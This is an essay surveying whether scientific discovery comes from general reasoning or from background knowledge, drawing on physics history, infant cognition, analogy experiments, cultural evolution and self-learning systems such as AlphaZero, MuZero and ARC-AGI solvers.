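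Zahavy argues that induction couldn't have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory made almost no errors that a learner could try to reduce. The main exception was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Deduction couldn't have produced the equivalence principle either, because it was one of the theory's premises. Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, and might even catch the mistake that delayed him by two years.

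Zahavy thinks the missing step was abduction based on simulated physical experience. Einstein imagined what a person in the box would feel and noticed that it matched the feeling of gravity. Language models have only words for such feelings. Zahavy suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds where they could act, for example by cutting the lift's cable, and see what happens.

If he is right, this supports a version of the knowledge-first view in which everyday physics has to come before theoretical physics, but reading about everyday physics isn't enough.

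Zahavy released the paper as a preprint in January 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning lists it for 2026 as *Position: LLMs can't jump*. As a position paper, it argues for a view and doesn't report any experiment that tested whether a model could make the jump.

Zahavy's case against induction is weaker than it looks. Newton's theory predicted falling bodies well, but it needed two kinds of mass that always turned out equal. A learner that prefers short descriptions has a reason to look for a theory with only one. Zahavy anticipates this argument and answers that general relativity looked simple only once it was finished, and that the theories leading to it were more complicated. This is a problem for a learner that accepts only immediate improvements, but less of a problem for one that can explore a complicated idea for years before judging it, as Einstein did.

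The claim about physical experience is also doubtful, because a reasoner that had never felt anything could notice the similarity between gravity and acceleration from the algebra. By Newton's equation, if gravitational and inertial mass are equal, every object accelerates at g whatever its mass. Every loose object in the accelerating box does the same relative to the box.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer another counterexample. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. Historians generally say that Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements of infrared radiation, and then introduced the units of energy to explain why the formula worked. Balani and Panda say instead that he had no data pointing to his answer, and that he was responding to an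 absurd result, since classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate infinite energy. Data mattered more than they allow, but they are still right that Planck didn't simulate a physical situation by imagining himself inside it.

They propose that a system can invent new axioms only if being wrong carries a physical penalty for it, for instance in energy. They cite tests in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% on harder problems while its uncertainty about its next words hardly changed. This suggests that the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. They didn't test whether penalizing errors would lead to better hypotheses.

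Balani and Panda also describe a reply by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by another route. Feynman began with quantum field theory and asked what kind of particle could carry gravity. Gravity acts over long distances, so the particle has no mass. Gravity also attracts and acts on light, so the particle must have two units of spin. The equations then follow largely by deduction. But Feynman already knew which equations he was trying to reach, and he used physics that didn't exist in 1915. His route shows that the jump Einstein needed depended on what Einstein already knew.

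Farmer (2026) argues in *Abduction Without a Body?* that physical experience is one way to reach a hypothesis, but a good diagram or notation can also reveal a hidden connection. In his example, a model saw a figure from research on gravitational waves, proposed that the mathematics was the same as in a method for mapping matter from distorted images of galaxies, and then checked the match. Farmer says this single case can't show that models are creative in general.

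Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to measure part of the jump. They gave models incomplete mathematical structures whose obvious completion broke a stated rule. In the simplest, a hidden set lies between one input and one output, and the obvious guess is that it has one element. But the rules require an operation that changes something in the set, keeps the element connected to the input fixed, and restores everything when applied twice. The set therefore needs at least three elements, one that stays fixed and two that swap.

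Fourteen models gave the obvious completion only once in 13,300 answers. On one main set of problems, three commercial models were right in 159 of 162 attempts. Models can therefore give up a natural assumption when a rule excludes it. But Shi and colleagues gave the models the rules and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to decide which assumption to give up.

*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's limit debatable for a more practical reason: AI systems have proposed scientific hypotheses whose predictions laboratories later confirmed. But those systems had been trained on modern science. For a fairer test, some researchers have tried to repeat Einstein's step with models trained only on older texts.

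### From the laws to everything else

In *More Is Different*, Philip Anderson doubted that someone who knew all the fundamental laws could rebuild the universe from them, partly because molecules don't always share the symmetry of the laws. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so averaged over time it has no preferred direction, as the laws would suggest. A sugar molecule is too large to flip this way. Living things make sugars of one handedness and not their mirror images, even though the laws of chemistry treat left and right alike.

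In *About Liquids* (1977), Victor Weisskopf imagined a group of brilliant theoretical physicists who had lived indoors since birth and never seen any natural structures. He thought they would use quantum mechanics to predict atoms, molecules, gases and solid crystals, but probably not liquids. Molecules in a gas move too fast for their attraction to hold them together, while in a crystal the attraction is strong enough to hold them in a regular pattern. A liquid is dense but disordered and exists only when motion and attraction are in balance, so it is harder to predict from general arguments.

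A computer would probably have helped Weisskopf's physicists. In 1964 Aneesur Rahman simulated 864 argon atoms, and they moved much as atoms do in real liquid argon. The physicists could have run a similar simulation and found a liquid without having thought of one. Rahman had an advantage, since he knew what to simulate and took the force between the atoms from earlier work on real argon. But simulations can also produce surprises. In 1957 Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright showed in a simulation that hard balls with no attraction between them form a crystal when packed closely enough, which many physicists had doubted.

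Even superconductivity, Anderson's best example, has become partly predictable. In 2017 researchers calculated that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen would superconduct at around 280 kelvin, close to room temperature, under about two million times normal air pressure. Two years later, experimenters measured about 250 kelvin at a somewhat lower pressure. The theorists already knew that superconductivity existed and had a theory of it, along with approximations that other physicists had tested on ordinary metals, so they weren't starting from the laws alone. Programs can find equations in data without such a theory, although people usually choose which quantities to measure.

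Chaos sets a different kind of limit. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double in a time T, a forecast that starts with an error e stays within a tolerable error E for a time

t = T × log₂(E/e)

If errors double every two days, making the initial measurements 1,000 times more precise extends the forecast by only about 20 days. For weather, the gain is smaller because errors in small eddies grow faster. Heninger and Johnson (2023) note in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past averages. More intelligence can't remove this limit on forecasts, since quantum effects guarantee some initial uncertainty.

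The averages may still be predictable. A reasoner can predict that a gate in a wet climate will rust without being able to predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next spring. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably. These limits apply equally to a reasoner that has read every book on weather, so they don't favour either view.

Accidents of history have to be observed, and it isn't always obvious which facts are accidents. In 1596 Johannes Kepler thought he could explain why there were exactly six planets. There are only five perfectly regular solids, and he fitted one into each of the five gaps between neighbouring planets. Astronomers found a seventh planet in 1781, and they now attribute the number and spacing of the planets largely to how the solar system happened to form.

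The genetic code, which determines how cells translate DNA into proteins, may be partly an accident too. Francis Crick suggested in 1968 that it could have become fixed early in the history of life because any later change would have damaged too many proteins at once. In the 1950s, theorists proposed elegant codes based on mathematics, but they were wrong. Biologists worked out the actual code between 1961 and 1966, mostly by adding artificial genetic material to cell extracts and seeing which proteins they made.

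## How people reason without the usual background

Einstein and Dirac were educated adults, so their work can't show what a mind could do without background knowledge. Nobody has studied a mind with none. But psychologists have studied babies, who have very little, and have found ways to make some of what adults know useless for a few minutes. In harsher cases from history, intelligent people ended up in places where their knowledge didn't apply.

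### What babies expect

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that babies have *core knowledge*. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes this as a set of concepts that appears early in life, with separate systems for physics, psychology, number and space. Babies expect objects to be solid and not to float in midair or suddenly disappear. They expect agents (people and anything else that acts by itself) to have goals and to pursue them efficiently.

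Babies can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things. The method relies on babies looking longer at events they find "unexpected or hard to process", as *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions* puts it. In *Better Together*, a study of 14-month-olds, each baby sat on a caregiver's lap in a dim room and watched short films. The caregiver wore darkened glasses so they couldn't see the film and react to it. The last frame stayed on the screen until the baby had looked away for more than two seconds or looked at it for 30 seconds in total.

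In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. Then an experimenter put a box behind it. Sometimes the screen hid the box as it rose, then stopped when it reached the box. At other times it swung through the full half-circle, as if the box had vanished. The babies looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already grown bored of that movement. They seemed to know that the hidden box still existed and that the screen couldn't pass through it.

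In 1992, Karen Wynn tested five-month-olds' understanding of number. The babies saw a doll on a small stage. A screen came up to hide it, and a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if they saw one doll than if they saw two.

Surprise also seems to help babies learn. *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events* describes experiments in which 11-month-olds saw an object break a physical rule, for instance by disappearing behind one screen and reappearing from behind another. They then explored the object more, and were more likely to learn something new about it, than babies who had seen it behave normally. Babies who saw an object pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who saw one float tended to drop it. This looks like a simple experiment, and it depends on having an expectation that can fail.

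A five-month-old has already had months to watch things, so these results don't prove that the knowledge is innate. Newly hatched chicks are better evidence. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reported on chicks that had never seen one thing hide another. When a familiar object disappeared, the chicks looked for it behind a screen big enough to hide it rather than one too small.

Some psychologists think the experiments on babies overstate what babies know. One group reported in 1999 that babies looked longer at the drawbridge's full swing even when there was no box, perhaps because they like movement. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* found a similar problem in an experiment on goals. The nine-month-olds had already looked more at one of two objects, so they might have looked longer at the other later just because it was less familiar. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based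 false-belief tasks* describes a long dispute over whether 15-month-olds understand that other people can have false beliefs, or whether something simpler explains where they look.

Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. At least one other laboratory could not reproduce Wynn's result with the dolls, but a 2017 analysis of 12 studies, covering 550 babies, found a modest average effect. A famous 2007 result about agents has been harder to reproduce. In the original small experiment, nearly all the babies reached for a character that had helped another up a hill and not for one that had pushed it down. When 37 laboratories repeated this with several hundred babies, only about half chose the helper.

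The case for core knowledge is therefore stronger for objects than for judgements about agents. Even if Spelke is right about all of it, the case for reasoning first is only slightly weaker. Someone who knows that hidden things continue to exist has fewer hypotheses to consider but still knows nothing about iron. Evolution could also have built in only a limited amount of knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, which could store at most about 750 megabytes, and it has to specify the whole body. Developers train large language models on many terabytes of text.

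### A video game without familiar objects

Adults rarely notice their most basic assumptions, because these are nearly always correct. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured some of them by changing how a simple game looked. The player had to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a pink monster. The researchers told players to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but didn't tell them the goal. They recruited 120 people for each version, and nobody played twice. The versions listed below all had the same layout and shortest route.

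| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replaced the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Patterns like those of platforms and ladders filled the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the patterns, but no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
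| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of this visual information hidden at once | about 20 | about 40 |

In the normal game, nearly all players got the key before going to the door. When the key and door were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. Players could still see that there were only a few blocks and that each might matter. When decoys removed this clue too, the time to finish the game rose from 4.3 minutes to 7.7.

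The last version took people about eleven times as long as the original. This may be an underestimate, because many players gave up, and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes. Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to persuade people to continue.

Knowing what keys and ladders are for helped, but it mattered less than two much more general assumptions, that things that stand out are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies acquire these kinds of knowledge in roughly the order of their importance in the game. They notice separate objects at about two months, group things by similarity a month or more later, and recognise particular objects quickly only at 18 months or more. With so few items, though, the match could be a coincidence.

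Another possible explanation is that the altered screens were just harder to look at and remember. Many players said they could finish the hardest version only by memorising it. To check this, the researchers trained a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game with similar changes. The program had no prior knowledge of keys, and most of the changes made no difference to it. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in assumption about visual similarity. This suggests that people slowed down because their knowledge no longer helped them. However, the program doesn't share people's memory limits, so the difficulty of viewing and remembering the screens may still explain part of the effect.

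In the simplest game the researchers tried, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 when the pictures meant nothing. The program needed about 4 million either way. Hiding the meanings roughly doubled the key presses people needed, but they still needed about 600 times fewer than the program. They still knew that things fall, how arrow keys work, and that games have goals. They may also have been much better at reasoning, and the experiment can't show how much each of these advantages helped.

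Knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed they had to reach the princess, and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it hit prizes hidden in the empty space.

### Remembering the answer without noticing it

Background knowledge helps with a new problem only if the reasoner realises it is relevant. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) studied this using a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour, and doctors can't operate. Strong rays would destroy the tumour along with the healthy tissue in front of it, while weak rays would harm neither. How could a doctor use the rays to destroy only the tumour?

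The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. In one experiment, only 8% of people thought of this. Others first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups that take different roads and arrive together. Of the people who read this story and knew to try using it, 76% solved the tumour problem.

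Gick and Holyoak then tested whether people would use the story without being told to. They asked 27 people to memorise three stories, including the one about the general, as if for a memory test, and then gave them the tumour problem. They told 12 people that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them found the answer. Only 3 of the other 15 did, and probably just one of those 3 had used the story. The two groups remembered the story equally well, so the people who failed had the information they needed but didn't connect it with the problem.

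When people had no other stories to memorise, 41% solved the tumour problem before getting a hint. Starting on the problem first and reading the story partway through didn't help. In Pedone, Hummel and Holyoak's (2001) summary of these experiments and a second set from 1983, about 10% of people found the answer with no story, about 30% found it with the story but no hint, and roughly another 50% found it with a hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the comparison and also found that people did significantly better with a hint.

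Broad knowledge gives a reasoner more useful analogies but also more irrelevant memories to search through, which is a difficulty for the breadth hypothesis. Gick and Holyoak's volunteers often failed to find the analogy even with only one story to remember, whereas Lenat and Feigenbaum's engineer would have to pick out water pipes from everything she had learned.

The people without a story didn't lack any basic knowledge either, since surely all of them knew that several people can lift a piano that is too heavy for one. The story helped because it presented that idea in a form close to the problem. It also narrowed people's thinking. Without a story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with only 2% of those who had read about the general.

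Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising too far because they had used a single problem and a few similar stories. In their 1983 experiments, people who compared two different stories with the same solution were more likely to apply that solution to a new problem without a hint, perhaps because the comparison drew attention to the general principle.

### Explorers who starved

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks human success depends much less on individual intelligence than people suppose. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably.

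In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two British ships to look for a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped them near King William Island. After 19 months, the 105 surviving men abandoned the ships, and all of them died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in this region for generations. In winter they found seals' breathing holes, waited beside them, and killed the seals with harpoons whose heads came loose inside the animal. They burned the fat in stone lamps and melted old sea ice for drinking water, because sea ice loses its salt over time. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and learned from the Netsilik, and his crew did well.

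Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian desert in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern, and the explorers learned to grind and cook it too. They ate several pounds a day and grew steadily weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers had apparently missed the steps in Yandruwandha cooking that made it safe. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

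These cases show that a group of capable adults can fail to work out a way of living in the time available, even when one exists. But they weren't fair tests of reasoning. Starving people can't run many experiments, some of Franklin's men were probably ill, and the island might not have fed 105 people in one place no matter what they knew. The explorers also had plenty of background knowledge, though much of it was unsuitable, such as how to sail large ships and preserve food in tins.

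Henrich also tells of a woman who lived alone on San Nicolas Island, off California, for 18 years until 1853. She built a shelter from whale bones and made clothes from bird skins, using skills she already had from growing up on the island.

His explanation is that culture accumulates. Each generation copies useful methods, changes a few, and passes them on, until the methods are better than anything one person could invent. People can follow them without knowing why they work. In the Colombian Amazon, for example, Tukanoan women prepare bitter manioc by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it and leaving parts of it to stand for two days. This removes the cyanide. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate poisoning, but enough cyanide can remain to cause illness years later. A cook who tested each step by its obvious results would conclude that several were unnecessary.

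This weakens the argument that people reasoned their way to everything in the textbooks. Some of what people know came from trial, error and faithful copying over many generations, and a clever individual might have made it worse. But manioc is an especially difficult case because the harm takes so long to appear. Chemists can now measure the cyanide directly, using methods they developed by experiment.

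### Byrnes's sealed datacentre

Steven Byrnes draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same history about what general learning can do. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an essay mainly about whether artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be ruthless, he points out that people have essentially the same brains as their ancestors in Africa tens of thousands of years ago. Yet humans invented language, science and technology without training data from any outside source. His account of learning from scratch includes the learning rules and wiring that a brain starts with.

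Byrnes imagines sealing millions of today's language models in a datacentre for the equivalent of thousands of years, with a virtual world to live in. He thinks they couldn't produce anything like the progress people have made since 30,000 BC.

Byrnes considers two ways models might store new knowledge. They could keep it as text and read it when needed, but he says that models struggle with large numbers of connected ideas unlike anything in their training, and new sciences would consist of such ideas. Or they could keep training on their own discoveries, which would require some way to decide which discoveries to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he argues, their errors would build up. They would need to select ideas by their consequences, as people do when a bridge falls down.

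In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a reader objected that people invented writing, so a perfect imitator of people would invent such things too. By this argument, models that failed to do so would only be poor imitators. Byrnes replied that models can imitate someone who knows a subject, or someone who has just spent a month studying it, but not the process of learning it. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand mathematics students would learn the mathematics and the usual mistakes, but not how to create a new branch of mathematics.

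The reader also suggested that adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent a great deal by taking careful notes. Byrnes imagined people from a century before linear algebra trying to invent it, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. He thought they would fail because a newcomer needs far more than an hour to learn ideas such as matrices and eigenvectors, so nobody would have time to add anything new.

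Byrnes's claim is a prediction, since nobody has run the datacentre experiment. It covers only present models, and he expects that someone will eventually build a system that could do it. If he is right, present models would fail because they lack a good way of learning more, even though they would start with far more knowledge than anyone had in 30,000 BC. That would count against the knowledge-first view.

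### One mind, one generation and a civilisation

In 2025, a critic objected to an earlier version of Byrnes's argument. The critic said that bright children can solve problems without going to school, but they still learn language and much else by copying adults, and no brilliant person was ever a feral child. The critic concluded that even a perfect copy of the brain's learning method would need a suitable environment and people to imitate.

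The very limited evidence from individuals supports the critic. Genie, a girl whose father had kept her in almost complete isolation, was 13 when the authorities in Los Angeles found her in 1970. She learned many words but never mastered grammar. Her father's abuse had also harmed her in other ways, so nobody can tell how much of her difficulty with grammar was due to isolation alone.

Deaf adults who have never been exposed to a sign language are a better case, because many grow up in ordinary families and communicate with gestures they have invented. A 2011 study tested four such people in Nicaragua who had jobs and used money. When they described groups of more than three things, they often held up the wrong number of fingers. They could see people using exact numbers every day, but they didn't develop such a system themselves. This fits Carey's account, in which children get beyond three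 or four by using a list of number words learned from others.

In reply to the critic, Byrnes cited Nicaraguan Sign Language as an example of what a group of children can do. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of deaf children together. Teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish and lip-reading, mostly without success. On the playground and the bus, the children combined the gestures they had used at home into a shared system, and younger children who joined them in the 1980s made it more regular and complex.

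Hearing people who mime a ball rolling down a hill with their hands usually show the rolling and the descent in a single movement. Many of the first deaf pupils did the same. Ann Senghas and colleagues reported in 2004 that younger signers more often used one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs are more useful because people can combine them with others to describe, for example, rolling upwards or falling without rolling.

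The critic had said that language probably took centuries or millennia to emerge. The children of Managua developed one in only a decade or two, with no grammar to copy, which is strong evidence for Byrnes on that point. But it may not be evidence for *general* reasoning, since many linguists think that evolution prepared children's brains for language in particular, and no one claims the same for a subject like chemistry. The children also had families, tools and a town full of people using language around them, even if they couldn't hear it.

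The first pupils started the language, but younger signers inherited a form of it that was more useful for thinking about space. In a 2010 experiment, researchers turned blindfolded signers around in a small room and asked them to find a hidden object. Those who had learned the language in its earlier form did worse than the younger signers, who had more consistent ways of signing left and right.

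Only a whole civilisation has gone from core knowledge to general relativity without outside help. It took roughly 100 billion people and some 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time progress was extremely slow. In 2004 Henrich proposed a simple model of why numbers might matter. Suppose each of the N people in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but the results vary, and β measures how much. A few people do better than the original, by luck or by having a good idea. For one common way of describing the variation, the highest skill in the group changes in each generation by an average of

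β(0.577 + ln N) − α

If α is seven times β, a group of 100 loses skill and a group of 10,000 gains it, and the break-even size is about 600 people. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have stopped making bone tools after the rising sea cut them off from Australia. Archaeologists dispute both the history and the explanation. The model also assumes that further improvements are always possible. But if the model is roughly right, part of humanity's long delay came from losses in copying. A machine that could copy its skills exactly would avoid those losses, so its α would be zero.

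Progress became much faster over the last four centuries, when people had printing, algebra and controlled experiments. Brains didn't change in that time, so a lack of intelligence or of things to observe can't fully explain why earlier progress was slow. A reasoner that had these methods from the start might need far less time than humanity did. Algebra and controlled experiments apply to any subject, so they are part of general reasoning rather than knowledge of the world. But people had to invent them, and nearly everyone who uses them today learned them from someone else.

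## Machines that learn without human-made data

Researchers can start a machine with random weights and record everything it receives, whereas nobody can raise a person without teachers. They can then list what the machine started with, see what it learned, and test whether that helps it with other tasks. The best-known successes have been in games.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop that connects a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and estimates how promising each move is and how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search uses these estimates to explore 800 continuations, mostly of promising moves, and counts how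 often it tried each move.

AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides according to these counts until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result and v is the result the network predicted. For each move, π is the share of the search it received and p is the probability the network gave it. The first term shrinks as v gets closer to z, and the second shrinks as p gets closer to π. A small extra term stops the weights from growing too large. The next search uses the improved network and finds better moves, which the network is then trained to predict.

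At first the network's estimates are useless. But the search applies the rules of the game, so it can detect checkmate when it reaches one. The network learns which positions are one move from checkmate, and later searches can look for moves that lead to those positions. As this repeats, the network's knowledge extends from the ends of games to earlier positions. The network becomes a store of results from earlier searches, much as Lenat and Feigenbaum described.

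After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a world-champion program that relied on decades of human work. In a match of 100 games, it won 28 and drew the rest. Its network directed the search so well that it needed to examine only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It had also rediscovered the twelve openings that people play most often.

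AlphaZero's makers gave it the complete rules, which worked as a perfect simulator of the game. They also supplied a network whose layout matched the board and a rough figure for how many legal moves a position usually has. The chess version then played 44 million games in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. That is about 200 times as many games as a person would play in 60 years at ten games a day.

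*Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the method, which hardly changed from game to game. But Silver and colleagues trained a new network from random weights for each game, so nothing the chess network had learned could help with shogi. AlphaZero is good evidence that a general learning method can replace human expertise within one domain, but Silver and colleagues didn't test whether learning transfers between domains.

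### MuZero

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal replies and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that replaced all of this with a model it learns for itself.

The model has three parts. The first turns recent positions, or images from a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and computes the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and estimates which action is best and how well the game will go. To plan, MuZero applies the second part repeatedly to follow different series of actions without playing them in the real game.

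To train, it takes a stretch of a game it has already played and runs the model five steps ahead, using the actions it actually took. It then adjusts all three parts together so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted results match how the game went, and the preferred actions match those the search chose.

This process does not require a hidden state to resemble the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the program can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. In Go, its model was still reliable in searches a hundred times longer than those in its training. MuZero also set a record on 57 Atari video games, beating the best earlier program in 42.

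MuZero, often described as learning without the rules, had some help with them. The game software supplied the legal moves for the current position, though not for the positions MuZero considered while planning. It also enforced the rules and reported the winner. For each Atari game, MuZero used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version that went back over old games with its latest network used only 200 million frames, about 39 days of play. Its typical score was lower, but still about seven times that of the human testers.

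MuZero has a world model, since it predicts what its actions will lead to, but the model only has to represent what affects the score. If a similar program's reward depended on how much weight a bridge could carry, it would have to represent how far the rust had spread, but not the rust's colour. A model trained for one goal may therefore transfer poorly to another, because it may leave out information the new goal requires, such as the colour of the rust when choosing paint.

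### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton want to extend this way of learning to the real world. They argue that useful human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and science, and that it can't contain discoveries nobody has made. A machine that learns from human thought also picks up human mistakes. One trained 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world.

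Silver and Sutton therefore propose agents that learn continuously over years, act through computers, telescopes or laboratory robots, and get their rewards from measurable results. For example, a health assistant might learn from changes in someone's resting heart rate, and an agent that designs materials might learn from how strong they are.

One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 proofs that people had written in a formal language, then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks every step. People therefore supplied only about 0.1% of the proofs.

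Silver and Sutton admit that earlier agents of this kind never moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended reality. Language models were far more versatile because they learned from human writing, but they lacked AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for itself. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to have both advantages and to learn "predominantly" from experience, which is a more cautious claim than Huang and Lin's promise of no pretraining at all.

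Games suited AlphaZero and MuZero because they could be played quickly and scored unambiguously. Suppose that testing a nail in a jar takes a week. With one jar, 44 million tests would take over 800,000 years. A million jars would reduce this to ten months but would cost more. A learner could also need fewer tests if it reused its results, as the more sample-efficient version of MuZero did.

Finding a good way to score the learner is harder. Proof checkers can confirm that a mathematical proof is correct, but no similar tool can confirm that a theory of rust is correct. Researchers could reward the learner for predicting the results of its own experiments, but it might then choose experiments whose results it already knew. Rewarding it for improving its predictions works better, though the learner could still spend years on improvements that nobody needs.

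### Puzzles with three examples

In the second version of the question, the learner gets only a few observations, and puzzles are a convenient way to study this. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a collection of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to shrink the large object and give it the colour of some scattered dots. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid.

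Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or facts about the world. But the puzzles assume the core knowledge that Spelke studies in babies, such as that the world contains separate objects and that they can be counted. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format with harder rules. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that two to ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and at least two of them solved it.

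Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, wanted to see how little data a machine needs to solve ARC-AGI puzzles. Their system, CompressARC, trains a new network on each puzzle alone, starting from 76,000 random weights.

The method relies on the same preference for short descriptions as Solomonoff's. Suppose someone has to send a friend the whole puzzle in as few bits as possible, including the missing grid, and may fill in the missing grid however they like. The cheapest way is to let it follow the same rule as the others, because a different rule would take extra bits. CompressARC's network turns an input z into all the grids of the puzzle at once, and training reduces this total:

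bits to specify z + bits to correct the network's errors on the known grids

The network's output for the missing grid is then its answer. CompressARC adjusts its weights a little at a time instead of searching through programs one by one. This adjustment takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the solver has to colour each box according to its position, with red at the top, blue at the bottom and so on. After 50 steps of training, the network had copied the lines. After 200 it was drawing patches of colour that stopped at the lines, and after 350 it had the right colours on the right sides. By the end, z contained little except the positions of the lines and the colour for each direction, which is close to how a person would state the rule. Liao and Gu admit this was a lucky run. In some other runs,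 the network lost part of this information and usually failed.

Liao and Gu put a lot of work into the network's design. It treats all colours, rotations and reflections alike, and it has built-in operations such as shifting a picture by one pixel. Liao and Gu did not train CompressARC on ARC's training puzzles, but they used those puzzles to improve the design.

Two comparisons show how much such design matters. When Liao and Gu trained a standard image-processing network on one puzzle at a time, it solved 0.75% of the puzzles, while CompressARC solved 20%. A program that searched through rules, without any training, had scored 40% on another set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. CompressARC works without pretraining because Liao and Gu built general knowledge about grids into it. They needed to add only a little, which gives some support to the reasoning-first view, but they knew what kind of puzzle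 to expect.

### What drove the scores of the small networks

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the Singapore company Sapient, attracted millions of views online in 2025. It has 27 million weights and two parts, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 and attributed the model's success to this two-level design, which it had based on the brain.

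ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* measured HRM's score at 32% on non-public puzzles, then changed one part of the system at a time to find the cause. An ordinary transformer, the type of network used in language models, came within about five percentage points of HRM's two-level design. Letting the system revise its answers mattered more, and a single revision raised the score by 13 points. Training on rotated and recoloured copies of the puzzles also helped a lot.

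Another of these experiments measured how much training on other puzzles helped the system. The original system had trained on the examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 in its test, but not on the test answers. When ARC Prize left out the other 560 puzzles, the score fell from 41% to 31%, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the system's success. The system also identifies each puzzle by a label, so it can't attempt a new puzzle until someone has trained it on that puzzle's examples.

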